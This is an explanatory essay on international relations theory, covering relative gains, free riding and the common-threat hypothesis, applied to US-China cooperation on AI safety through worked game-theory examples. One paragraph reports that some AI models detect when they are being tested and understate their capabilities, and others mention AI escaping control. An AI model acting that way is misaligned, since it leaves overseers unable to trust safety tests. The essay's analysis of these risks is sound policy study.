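# Relative gains, free riding and unequal exposure when rival states face a common threat

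## What it means for rivals to share a danger unequally

A common threat is a danger that would harm two rival states and that neither wants to see happen. Climate change and pandemics are familiar cases, and many researchers now count advanced artificial intelligence as another. Scholars of international relations disagree about how rivals will respond. Some expect them to put the rivalry aside. Others expect each to worry that the other will gain more from cooperating, or to leave the work to the other. The problem gets harder when one rival has more to lose or did more to cause the danger.

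### Anarchy, gains and public goods

The theory starts from anarchy, which in this field means that no authority above states can make them keep their agreements. A firm can sue over a broken contract, but no court with a police force behind it enforces arms treaties between states. States therefore "cannot guarantee that they will adhere to their promises", as Oye wrote in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). Oye also pointed out that both arms races and arms control occur under anarchy, as do both trade wars and tariff truces. The lack of an enforcer makes cooperation risky, but it cannot by itself explain why rivals cooperate in some cases and not in others.

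How states count their gains may be part of the explanation. A state's absolute gain is what it gets from a deal compared with having no deal, and its relative gain is what it gets compared with what its partner gets. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, gave the example of a deal that brings one state 25 units of some good and its partner 60, so that the first state's absolute gain is 25 and its relative gain is minus 35. Whether that state signs depends on which gain it considers. Lieshout insisted that the starting point matters too, since a state that does better than its partner from a deal may still have been better off without one.

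Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* describes this as the problem that divides two schools of thought. Neoliberal institutionalists, who think international institutions can help states cooperate, assume that states care mainly about absolute gains. Structural realists, who trace state behaviour to the lack of any higher authority, expect more conflict because they assume that states care largely about relative gains.

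In economics, a public good is a benefit that reaches everyone, whether or not they helped to provide it, and that one party can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives the eradication of a disease as an example. Ocean fish are not a public good because each catch leaves fewer for other fleets, even though nobody can easily keep those fleets out. Nor is a satellite network, which many can use at once, because its owner can exclude outsiders.

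Free riding is enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. A state free rides when it burns as much coal as before and enjoys the milder climate that results from other states' emission cuts. Friendly states are as tempted to do this as rivals are.

Exposure is how much a state would lose if the danger came about. A low-lying island is more exposed to rising seas than a mountain state. Responsibility is how far a state's own conduct counts as a cause of the danger. A country that industrialised early and burned coal for two centuries bears more responsibility for climate change than one that has barely begun to industrialise. A state can be highly exposed to a danger it did little to cause. Blomquist and colleagues quote an estimate that the poorest tenth of the world's population has produced less than 1% of carbon dioxide emissions, although poor communities are among those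 that climate disruption hits hardest.

### Which AI dangers rivals share

Experts from rival countries name much the same AI dangers. Scientists who met in Venice in 2024 warned that loss of human control over advanced AI, or malicious use of it, could be catastrophic for all of humanity, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Experts usually also name accidents that spread across borders.

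Loss of control is the clearest candidate for a common threat, because a system that had escaped everyone's control would give neither rival an obvious advantage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, defines loss of control as a scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. According to the report, the systems of February 2026 lacked the capabilities for this. The warning signs have since become harder to dismiss. By July, Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, described behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing. Some models can tell when they are being tested and may then understate what they can do.

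Misuse by terrorists or criminals is a more immediate danger. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, one of a set of essays by American and Chinese members of an unofficial security dialogue, describes attackers who run hundreds or thousands of AI agents in parallel to find weak points in a bank or a power company, and amateurs who get expert-level help with a biological weapon. One country's precautions offer only partial protection. If only American or only Chinese developers block a dangerous request, the attacker uses the other country's model, which Chan calls "safety arbitrage". Models whose parameters anyone can download add to the problem because a developer cannot recall them. Casper and Mindermann estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

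AI can cause harm across borders without anyone intending it. For example, an AI agent that manages payments or electricity might fail in one country and disrupt neighbouring countries through shared networks. Blomquist and colleagues compare the problem to disease control, where monitoring has to cover every region because an outbreak can start anywhere. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a World Internet Conference report by a largely Chinese group of experts with some foreign members, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses.

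This list leaves out what many governments fear most about AI, which is what a rival might do with it. A cyberattack by one state on the other, or a military lead won by one of them, is a danger to one side and possibly an opportunity for the other, so it is part of the rivalry rather than a shared danger. The World Internet Conference report excludes military uses and states that it does not speak for any country. Agreement of this kind is therefore evidence that experts on both sides recognise the same dangers, but weaker evidence that the two governments would give up anything to reduce them.

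### Two states and one safety measure

An example with invented numbers illustrates the incentives. States A and B are rivals, and each would lose 100 units in an AI catastrophe. Each can take one safety measure, such as making its developers test their strongest models before release. A state that takes the measure loses 6 units, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 5 percentage points for both.

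Cutting the chance of losing 100 by 5 percentage points is worth 0.05 × 100 = 5 to each state, on average. If both act, each gets that benefit twice and gives up 6 to act, which leaves 5 + 5 − 6 = 4. If A acts alone, A gets 5 − 6 = −1, while B gets 5 without acting. If neither acts, both get 0.

| | B acts | B does not act |
|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −1, B gets 5 |
| **A does not act** | A gets 5, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

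Zero in this table stands for the situation with no measures, however dangerous that is. Suppose the probability of catastrophe starts at 20%, so that each state expects to lose 20. If both act, the probability falls to 10%, and each expects to lose 10 and spends 6 on measures. The total is 16, which is 4 better than before. Any starting probability of 10% or more gives the same four results.

If B does nothing, A gets −1 by acting or 0 by waiting. If B acts, A gets 4 by acting or 5 by waiting. A does better by 1 if it waits, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both wait and get 0 each, when they could have had 4 each by acting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

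This can happen even if neither state cares about the other's position, since A holds back only to save 6. Blomquist and colleagues describe a more hostile version, in which a state hesitates to spend on AI safety because it fears that its competitor will put the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. The two cases may look the same from outside, because both states want less danger and do little to reduce it, but they need different remedies. A promise that B will pay its share resolves the first worry, but it resolves the second only if B's spending on safety leaves less for weapons.

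The example also shows how absolute and relative gains differ. When both states act, each has an absolute gain of 4 and a relative gain of 0. When A acts alone, B finishes 6 ahead, which is the amount A gave up by acting. The reduction in danger does not affect this gap because it is worth the same to both. A state that cared only about its position relative to its rival would therefore be indifferent to the joint deal.

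This result depends on several simplifications. Both states know the numbers, and both would suffer equally, though a later version of the example drops the assumption of equal harm. The benefits of the two measures also add up, so each measure helps even without the other. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety problems instead depend on the weakest link. If carelessness in either country were enough to cause a catastrophe, A's measure alone might achieve nothing. A would then lose 6 and gain nothing, and B would have no benefit to free ride on.

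### What a deal distributes

In the example, the two states can differ only in who pays for the measures. A real agreement between rivals also distributes a reduction in danger and side effects on power.

The reduction in danger is a public good, but its value to each state depends on that state's exposure, and it is hard to rank states by their exposure to AI. A country whose hospitals, banks and power grid all run on connected software has a lot to lose from a large cyberattack. Yet Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection as Chan, argues that many developing countries face heightened exposure to AI-enabled crime and disinformation because they lack the means to respond. It is therefore not obvious whether a rich country with more at stake should want a deal more than a poor one with less protection.

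The burden of safety measures is distributed differently from the danger. The World Internet Conference report recommends that, where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, developers test for dangerous capabilities before release, set limits in advance and keep the ability to shut a system down. This work takes staff, computing power and time, and most of the burden falls on the countries where the developers are based. Chan notes that American and Chinese laboratories build the vast majority of the world's top models. Other countries may bear a different burden, since developing states have reason to fear that safety rules will slow their access to the technology.

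Chan also speaks of the two countries' special "responsibility" to act. This duty comes from being able to help, so a state can accept it without admitting that it caused the danger. Responsibility for causing the danger leads to a more bitter argument about who should pay. Blomquist and colleagues observe that most AI risks may come from a few countries, while the consequences reach everyone. Climate negotiators responded to a similar mismatch with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all states share the task but have different duties.

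Cooperation has a side effect when a joint measure changes the rivals' relative power as well as reducing the danger. AI safety work is prone to such side effects because some of it also makes AI more capable. Research into a model's inner workings, for instance, can help people supervise it but also help them build a stronger one. Blomquist and colleagues think that other measures, such as access controls and incident response plans, are easier to separate from capability. Casper and Mindermann are more optimistic. They hold that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what is learned often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. Their claim is about research, however, and rules that delay a model's release could weaken the leader's position much more.

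Keeping these apart also helps answer an objection to the whole debate. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), an essay a political scientist wrote for students, argues that all gains are relative because anything important enough to fight over is divisible, so one side can get more only if the other gets less. Its example is the 1993 agreement between China and India over their disputed border, which confirmed a line that left India with less than it wanted. The argument works for territory, relative power and a fixed bill that two states have to split, but not for a lower chance of catastrophe, which both states can have in full.

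Rivals can therefore face a common danger but benefit unequally from a deal to reduce it. Suppose A and B agree to test their strongest models before release and to share their testing methods. B depends more on vulnerable networks, so the agreement spares it the larger expected loss. A has more developers at the frontier and bears most of the delay. B's engineers are behind, so they learn more from the shared methods than A's do. Even if both governments fully believed the scientists' warnings, A could still think this a poor bargain. In other circumstances the advantages might offset one another, for example if B paid more of the cost in return for its greater protection.

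The rivals' response then depends on which consideration matters most to them. On one view, the common threat overrides the rivalry, because a state that faces disaster will accept a deal that makes it safer even if its rival benefits more. The political scientist Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), argued instead that states resist any deal that leaves a partner ahead, even when refusing means forgoing a large absolute gain. On the free-riding view, the main obstacle is that each state wants the danger reduced but hopes the other will bear the burden.

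## The case that a common threat overrides rivalry

The common-threat hypothesis, which holds that a shared threat overrides rivalry, dates back at least to 1904, when the German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *The Sociology of Conflict* that even bitter enemies will join forces against a common enemy. In one of his examples, radical Whigs in the British parliament sided with their Tory opponents to bring down Robert Walpole's Whig ministry, because each camp thought Walpole leaned too far towards the other.

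Simmel argued that the more the partners in such a coalition differ, the fewer interests they share, until in the extreme case they share only an interest in self-preservation. Most of these coalitions are therefore defensive. They hold together best under a lasting threat that does not turn into open fighting, and they often break up once the threat has gone, as the Greek coalition did after the Persian danger passed.

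Lewis Coser (1956), in *The Functions of Social Conflict*, also held that conflict with one party can unite others who were hostile to each other. But according to Levy's summary in *Domestic Politics and War*, Coser thought outside conflict makes a group more united only if the group already has some cohesion and its members generally believe the danger threatens all of them rather than only some. Otherwise the conflict divides the group further.

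Researchers have mostly tested this idea by studying unity within one country, with mixed results. Stein (1976), in *Conflict and Cohesion*, reviewed research from several disciplines and concluded that outside conflict does not always increase cohesion. Murray (2017), in *The “Rally-'Round-the-Flag” Phenomenon and the Diversionary Use of Force*, reports that across 41 international crises between 1950 and 1985, Americans' approval of their president rose by an average of only 1.4 percentage points. Full-scale wars and the attacks of 11 September 2001 produced large rises, which faded as the sense of threat did. This pattern fits Coser's point that the danger has to threaten everyone. It is weaker evidence about rival states, because Americans already shared a country, while rivals may lack even the minimum of cohesion that Coser required.

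Stephen Walt's balance-of-threat theory, set out in *The origins of alliances* (1987), holds that states form alliances against whatever threatens them most, which need not be the most powerful state. Walt found that Middle Eastern states between 1955 and 1979 were more likely to join forces against a threatening power than to side with it, and that ideology and foreign aid mattered less. If that is right, two governments that dislike each other's political systems can still become partners.

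The threats Walt wrote about were other states, though. An ally against a hostile state usually helps by adding its own strength, so no member of the alliance has to become weaker. Much of the danger from AI comes from what the rivals themselves build, and reducing it may require them to slow down. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology recounts that Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev at their 1985 summit whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States. Gorbachev said it would, but promising help against an invader is easier than giving up a technology that one's partner might secretly keep.

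### How a shared danger can change the incentives

Economists have tried to explain why a common enemy would increase cooperation even among people who care only about themselves. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) surveys this work and counts nature as a possible enemy. Some studies use experiments to look for changes in people's behaviour. Others model coalitions against a third player, or the principle that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Another explanation is that a threat can make each player's effort more critical, which suits rival states best because it requires no friendship.

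Whether a common threat overrides rivalry depends on how the players' efforts combine. Kris De Jaegher and Britta Hoyer compare two cases in *Cooperation and the common enemy effect*. When the threat is natural, everyone's protection equals the sum of the players' efforts, which leads to a prisoner's dilemma. When the threat is an enemy who can attack the least prepared player, everyone's protection equals the smallest effort.

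In the earlier example, each of two states would lose 100 in a catastrophe and could take a safety measure that cost 6, and the benefits of the two measures added up. Suppose instead that the probability of catastrophe falls by 10 percentage points if both states act and not at all if only one does. If both act, each state's expected loss falls by 10 at a cost of 6, a net gain of 4.

| | B acts | B does not act |
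|---|---|---|
| **A acts** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets −6, B gets 0 |
| **A does not act** | A gets 0, B gets −6 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B acts, A does better by acting too, since 4 is better than 0. If B does nothing, A does better by doing nothing too, since acting alone would bring no benefit and leave it 6 worse off. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) retells the story, in which a group of hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but each could catch a rabbit alone.

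In a prisoner's dilemma, A gains by holding back even if it is certain that B will act, so more trust does not help. In a stag hunt, A wants to act if B does, so it needs to be confident enough that B will. With these numbers, joint action is worth 10 to A and acting costs it 6, so A should act if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to do so. If the catastrophe would cost each state 1,000, joint action is worth 100 to A, and the threshold falls to 6%. A bigger danger therefore reduces how much trust the two states need.

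A large enough loss can even remove the prisoner's dilemma. In the original example, A's own measure was worth 5 to A and cost 6. If A stood to lose 200 in the catastrophe instead of 100, the measure would be worth 10, and A would take it whatever B did. *By-product mutualism with evolving common enemies* (De Jaegher, 2017) discusses a similar hypothesis from biology, that organisms in a harsh enough environment cooperate out of self-interest and benefit others as a by-product.

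Misuse of AI looks more like the stag hunt, since criminals who can choose between American and Chinese models will use whichever has the weaker safeguards, as Chan warned. However, an intelligent attacker does not always encourage joint defence. In De Jaegher and Hoyer's model (*Collective action and the common enemy effect*, 2016), the attacker's intelligence makes a difference only if the defenders move first and visibly, so that the attacker can see who is exposed, and if the attacker cannot commit to striking at random. The visibility requirement seems realistic for AI, since attackers can usually test a public model's safeguards before they rely on it.

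### The argument from total loss

A large enough common threat can also outweigh concern about relative gains. Suppose an agreement cuts the probability of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and also gives B technical knowledge worth 20 units, and that A objects to each unit of B's lead as strongly as to losing a unit itself. If the catastrophe would cost each state 100 units, A gains 10 from the agreement and B gains 30. A refuses because the gap of 20 outweighs its own gain. If the catastrophe would cost each state 1,000 units, A gains 100 and B gains 120. A signs because its own gain now outweighs the gap, which is still 20.

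In this example A still minds that B comes out ahead. The hypothesis goes further for a catastrophe that would destroy both states, since neither would have a relative position left to defend. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on the race to build artificial superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), quotes Nathan Sears, who reasons that no state can exist without humanity, so a threat to human survival is also a threat to national survival. The paper assumes that states put their own survival and security first, a view known as defensive realism. Such a state values a lead over its rival because the lead makes it safer, and a lead that makes extinction more likely defeats that purpose. The argument would not persuade a state that wanted to be ahead for its own sake, since the destruction of both states would not leave it behind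 its rival.

Few dangers are total and expose every state equally. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, bases its case for cooperation on outcomes "catastrophic for all of them simultaneously". But its list includes cyberattacks and mass manipulation, which states can also use against each other, and it reports that hostile states already use advanced models to automate cyberattacks. Even losing control of AI might not destroy everyone.

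If both states survive a disaster, one may emerge stronger. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) argue that the United States and China both want the human race to survive, but that their interests diverge "in between the extreme upside and downside possibilities of AI", over relative gains and the distribution of power. A single event can threaten a country's relative position and still benefit its people. When the Chinese company DeepSeek launched its R1 model in 2025, President Trump called it a wake-up call for American AI but also said that Americans would benefit from DeepSeek's greater efficiency.

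Brundage and Werner conclude that the United States should both compete with China and cooperate with it on safety, much as the Cold War superpowers signed arms control agreements while competing for nuclear dominance. This is a more modest claim than the common-threat hypothesis, because the rivalry continues and the shared danger only allows some exceptions to it.

Even a threat to human survival may not override rivalry when states are unsure how likely it is. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end either in loss of control or in a decisive Chinese military advantage. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build, because waiting seems twice as risky, even though it knows that building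 threatens human survival.

This result depends on treating Chinese dominance as equally bad as extinction. Suppose China would also run a 10% risk of losing control, so that waiting carries a 2% risk of extinction and an 18% risk of Chinese dominance. If dominance is only a third as bad as extinction, the combined risk is equivalent to an 8% risk of extinction, and the United States does better to wait. Even if dominance is as bad as extinction, the United States would wait if it could be confident that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10%.

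### Whether anyone could win an AI race

A government that expects to win the race to very powerful AI may not see the danger as common, but Brundage and Werner doubt that either the United States or China can keep such AI to itself. They observe that Chinese systems tend to match the best American ones after some months, and that export controls on chips only postpone China's progress.

Katzke and Futerman argue that even the winner of a race to superintelligence would be in danger. For the sake of argument, they accept the view of the race's supporters that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. A rival would then have strong reasons to steal the leading project's results or attack its data centres before it succeeded. A system able to defeat the world's armies would also threaten its own makers if it escaped their control,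 and a race would leave them less time to prevent that. Even a controlled system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country.

For these reasons Katzke and Futerman treat the race as a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspection need not be perfect. They are hopeful about inspection because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that are hard to hide, though they concede that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

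The argument depends heavily on valuing sole ownership of a superintelligence at 2. A government confident that it could control one might value sole ownership at 12. Racing would then be its better choice whatever the rival did, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, points out more generally that changing how players rank the outcomes can turn one of these games into the other. Leaders may also mind a concentration of power less than their citizens do, since the leaders might hold that power. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons for a low number, but those reasons can affect what a government does only if it accepts them.

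Babic and Wong also think AI resembles a stag hunt, for a different reason. They think "race" is the wrong word because racers compete for a prize they cannot share, whereas many countries can use the same AI model at once. Their stag is partly the gains from commercial AI and partly the avoidance of mistakes, such as an escalation caused by one side overestimating the threat from the other. But a stag hunt also requires each side to prefer joint success to a lead of its own, so being able to share a model is not enough, and two countries cannot both have a military lead. Their essay makes a better case for ordinary cooperation between rivals than for the claim that a grave danger overrides their rivalry.

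### What the hypothesis needs

For the hypothesis to hold in a particular case, several things have to be true:

1. Both governments, and not only their scientists, believe that the danger is real.
2. Each government expects its own losses to be very large compared with any advantage that a deal would give its rival.
3. Neither government expects to escape the disaster, to recover from it much faster than its rival, or to win first and so avoid it.
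4. Each government thinks that its own measures would make a real difference, either alone or together with its rival's.
5. If the measures work only when both states take them, each trusts the other enough, or can check well enough, to risk going ahead.

If the hypothesis is right, cooperation should grow as leaders come to fear the danger more and shrink once the danger passes, as Simmel expected. Joint statements are weak evidence because states give up little by signing them. The evidence would be much stronger if a leading state gave up part of its lead to reduce the danger, or let its rival inspect something it would normally keep secret. If a state plainly believed in the danger and still refused such a deal because its rival would gain more, that would count against the hypothesis.

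## The case that states still ask who gains more

Joseph Grieco wrote *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* against neoliberal institutionalism, a theory that shared most of realism's premises but was more hopeful about cooperation. Two neoliberal institutionalists, Robert Keohane in *After Hegemony* (1984) and Robert Axelrod in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), accepted that states look after themselves under anarchy. Keohane wanted to show that, even on these premises, realism's pessimism about cooperation "is exaggerated".

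This school sees cheating as the main obstacle. Two states may both want a deal but refuse to sign because neither can be sure the other will keep it.

Axelrod's remedy was repetition. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 4 if both take a safety measure, and a state that skips the measure while the other takes it gets 5. Suppose the two states face this choice every year, and a state that is cheated once never cooperates again. Cheating then brings 5 this year and nothing afterwards, while keeping the deal brings 4 every year. A state does better by keeping the deal if it values a payoff next year at more than a fifth of the same payoff this year. Institutions can help by bringing the same states together regularly and exposing cheats before they have gained much.

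Grieco objected that this deals only with cheating, which is one of two obstacles to cooperation. The calculation assumes that a state looks only at its own returns. Arthur Stein, who made the same assumption in his work on institutions, had acknowledged that it is "very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest". If states also care how much their partners gain, they would still turn down some deals under an institution that prevented all cheating.

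### Waltz's question and Grieco's formula

The structural realist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a state that feels insecure must ask more than whether both sides will gain from working together. It must also ask "Who will gain more?", because its partner might use a larger share of the gains to harm it later.

Grieco turned this into a general account of what states want. In a passage that Lieshout quotes, he called them "defensive positionalists", whose basic aim in any relationship is to "prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". Such a state fears falling behind because its security depends on its relative strength, but it does not need to get ahead, so it would sign a deal that benefited both sides equally.

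Grieco expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's own gain from a deal, W is its partner's gain, and U is the deal's value to the state after accounting for the gap between the two gains. The sensitivity coefficient, k, is the weight the state gives to that gap. If k is 0, the state cares only about its own gain. If k is 1, each unit of the partner's lead bothers it as much as losing a unit of its own.

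In the earlier example, the agreement lowers the risk of catastrophe and also gives B technical knowledge, so A gains 10 and B gains 30. The agreement is worth 10 to A if k is 0, nothing if k is 0.5, and −10 if k is 1. In general, A accepts an uneven deal only if k is less than A's gain divided by the gap between the two gains, which here is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. If the catastrophe would be ten times as harmful, the limit rises to 5, because A's gain grows to 100 while the gap stays at 20.

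Grieco's formula is therefore less strict than his text. In the text, states refuse to cooperate whenever they expect their partners to gain more, but under the formula a state with a moderate k accepts many such deals. Lieshout illustrated this with a deal that brings one state 25 and its partner 60. The first state refuses under the rule in the text, but with a k of 0.7 the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it narrowly accepts.

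Lieshout also complained that Grieco ignored what happens without a deal. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more than it does from an alliance against a common enemy, but it will still join if the alternative is certain destruction. The formula covers this case if V includes the losses that a deal prevents. Grieco's theory then allows a large enough danger to outweigh a rival's lead, and the dispute is about how large k is compared with the danger.

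### What makes a state more sensitive

Grieco expected k to be higher with a long-term adversary than with an old ally, and higher over security than over economic welfare. He also expected it to be higher where states can easily turn their gains into power and use that power in other fields. On all these counts, k should be high between the United States and China over AI. They are rivals, the technology has military uses, and a general-purpose system that helps with cyber operations can also help with weapons research or industry.

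Grieco held that k stays above zero even between allies, so a common threat that turned two rivals into partners would reduce their concern about the gap without removing it. There is reason to expect a smaller reduction when the threat is AI than when it is a hostile state. Two countries facing the same enemy each have some reason to welcome the other's growing strength, since a stronger ally helps to hold the enemy off. But B's better chips or larger data centres would not protect A from an AI system that had escaped human control.

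*External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation* (Niou and Zeigler, 2019) reaches a more hopeful result in a model of rivals who join forces against a common threat. It finds that distrust between the partners leads them to commit more resources to the fight and free ride less. That makes sense when the resources are troops, which could also protect a state from its ally. But testing an AI model for dangerous capabilities gives a state no comparable protection against its rival, so rivalry provides no extra reason to do it.

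Lieshout adds that k depends on how evenly matched two states are. A state far ahead of its partner can tolerate the partner's gains, and the weaker state has little wish to quarrel. As the two approach equality, even a small increase in one side's strength starts to look threatening, especially when neither can predict what the other will do. If Chinese models trail the best American ones by months, as Brundage and Werner observe, the two countries are close to the point where Lieshout expects the most sensitivity. He also argues that states become less sensitive as they invest in a successful joint arrangement, because they have more to lose if it fails. Starting cooperation between rivals may therefore be harder than sustaining it.

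### When both sides gain equally

In the symmetrical prisoner's dilemma, joint action brings each state 4. Because their gains are equal, the deal is worth 4 to A however sensitive A is to gaps in gains (k). Unequal losses from a catastrophe would open a gap, but here both states would suffer equally. Grieco's argument therefore gives A no reason to refuse this deal.

Concern for relative gains gives A a stronger reason to cheat. If B acts and A does not, A gets 5 and B gets −1, which puts A ahead by 6. With a k of 0.5, A values this outcome at 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. If the two states repeat the game every year, A must care more about the future to keep cooperating.

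| A's k | Value to A if both act | Value to A if only B acts | How much A must value next year compared with this year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | More than 20% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 8 | More than 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 11 | More than 64% |

Cheating and relative gains are harder to separate than Grieco suggests by treating them as two obstacles to cooperation, because a rival that cheats both saves money and gets ahead. Detecting cheating early is therefore worth more between rivals, since it limits both the savings and the advantage.

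In the stag hunt, A previously had to be more than 60% sure that B would act, since it gained 4 from joint action and lost 6 by acting alone. With a k of 0.5, A needs to be more than 90% sure, because it now also fears taking a loss that its rival avoids. Once k exceeds two-thirds, A prefers to hold back even if it is certain that B will act, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

But this happens so easily only because the stakes are modest. If a catastrophe would lower each state's payoff by 1,000, joint action is worth 94 to each, and a k of 0.5 raises the confidence A needs from 6% to just 9%. A's k would have to exceed 15 before the game became a prisoner's dilemma. This agrees with a general result in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991). Between two states, concern about relative gains hinders cooperation and helps justify treating anarchy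 as a prisoner's dilemma, but it matters much less if the absolute payoffs do not already form one.

### The evidence from trade

In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco tested his theory on trade between allies. The Tokyo Round of trade negotiations in the 1970s had produced codes on non-tariff barriers, which are obstacles to imports other than customs duties. For instance, a government might buy only from national firms or set technical standards that foreign products fail to meet. Grieco asked whether realism or liberal institutionalism better explained how governments responded to these codes, concentrating on the United States and the European Community.

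This was a demanding test for realism because the Americans and the Europeans were allies, expected to trade with each other indefinitely, and had negotiated the codes in the same forum. If institutions secure cooperation by discouraging cheating, all the codes should have worked about equally well, but by Grieco's account they did not. The Europeans were most reluctant over government purchasing and technical standards, where they thought American firms would gain more. Grieco concluded that strains in international institutions "may be rooted in their failure to bring about a balanced sharing" of gains and costs (quoted in Milner 1992, *International Theories of Cooperation Among Nations*).

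But governments resist trade deals for many reasons. Milner's main criticism of the literature on cooperation, including Grieco's book, is that it neglects domestic politics. A European maker of telephone equipment that depended on state contracts would have lobbied against opening them to American competitors, whatever the effect on the balance of power. A minister who gave in would have looked like a defensive positionalist.

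Hard bargaining can look like concern about relative gains. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two stages. States first bargain over which deal to adopt, then have to enforce it. A deal is easier to enforce if they expect it to last, because a state that cheated would lose many years of benefits. But they then also have more reason to hold out for better terms. Two states that care only about their absolute gains may therefore spend years without an agreement, each complaining that the other's proposal is unfair.

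A demand for compensation does not show whether a state cares about relative gains or is only bargaining hard. Suppose B offers A a side payment to make the uneven AI agreement acceptable. Each unit paid adds 1 to A's gain and narrows the gap by 2, so it is worth 3 to A if k is 1. A payment of 4 then turns a deal worth −10 into one worth 2. A hard bargainer with a k of 0 might demand the same 4. The two states would behave differently only if B refused to pay. The hard bargainer should eventually accept the original terms, since it would rather gain 10 than nothing, while the state with a k of 1 would rather have no deal.

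Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, thought the evidence for relative-gains seeking was weak for a similar reason. He argued that earlier studies had exaggerated their findings by not separating policies meant to protect a country's security from policies meant to make it richer. He studied two pairs of states with serious reasons to fear each other, Britain and Germany before the First World War and the United States and Japan before the Second, and found that relative economic gains had not been very important in either case.

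Liberman argues that this happened because several great powers were competing at once. In such a system alliances can shift, and a state that cuts its trade with one rival is unlikely to make itself safer. He adds that trade between the states that most threaten each other tends to produce small relative gains. Economic conflict can also make a threat worse, so a government that refuses a deal to hold a rival back may make that rival more hostile.

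Liberman's two cases suggest that states do not always act on relative gains. But both ended in war, so a realist could reply that Britain and the United States were wrong to keep trading. Waltz's claim that insecure states *must* ask who gains more can be read as a prediction or as advice. If realists treat every case of profitable trade with an enemy as a mistake, no such case can count against the theory.

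AI also differs from ordinary trade in ways that support Grieco's argument. American controls on exporting advanced chips to China cost American firms sales, and their declared purpose is to protect national security by limiting what a rival can do. The government gives up an absolute gain partly to deny its competitor a larger one, which is much closer to what Grieco described than European reluctance over purchasing rules. However, chips are a component of the rival's AI capability, and a safety agreement need not be. The controls show that k is above zero for some AI transactions, but not that either government would reject a large reduction in a danger it believed in.

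### How many states are competing

Snidal's best-known reply to the realists is that concern about relative gains matters less as the number of states grows. Suppose A has a k of 1 but weighs its own gain against its average gap with the other states. B's extra 20 then counts for less because B is only one of several rivals.

How much less depends on what the outsiders get. In a trade deal they may get nothing, so A moves ahead of them even as it falls behind B. With one outsider, A is 20 behind B and 10 ahead of the outsider, so on average it is 5 behind. The deal that was worth −10 to A is now worth 10 − 5 = 5. If A refused the deal, it would give up its lead over the outsider.

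An agreement to reduce a common danger gives A no such lead over outsiders, because lower risk is a public good and every outsider also gains 10. With one outsider, the average gap is now 10 and the agreement is worth nothing to A.

| Number of states | Worth to A if outsiders gain nothing | Worth to A if outsiders share the lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −10 | −10 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 14 | 6 |

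Snidal's effect still appears in the last column, but it is weaker. More states make cooperation easier partly because two partners can gain on everyone else, and a common danger removes that reason.

The calculation also assumes that A worries about all states equally. If A cares only about B, the deal is worth −10 no matter how many other countries exist. If A gives B four-fifths of its attention and divides the rest among four outsiders who share the lower risk, the weighted gap is 16 and the deal is worth −6. American officials who debate AI worry mostly about China, and a gain for Canada or Brazil does little to ease that worry. American and Chinese laboratories build nearly all the most capable models, so the relevant number of states is closer to two than to the nearly two hundred that exist. Snidal himself accepted that relative gains may shape cooperation when a few states dominate.

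In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. Snidal responded with a further proof that the effect of the number of states did not depend on those assumptions. Such a proof can show that the effect is robust within a family of models, but the issue for AI depends on whether a government in fact divides its worries among many rivals or fixes them on one.

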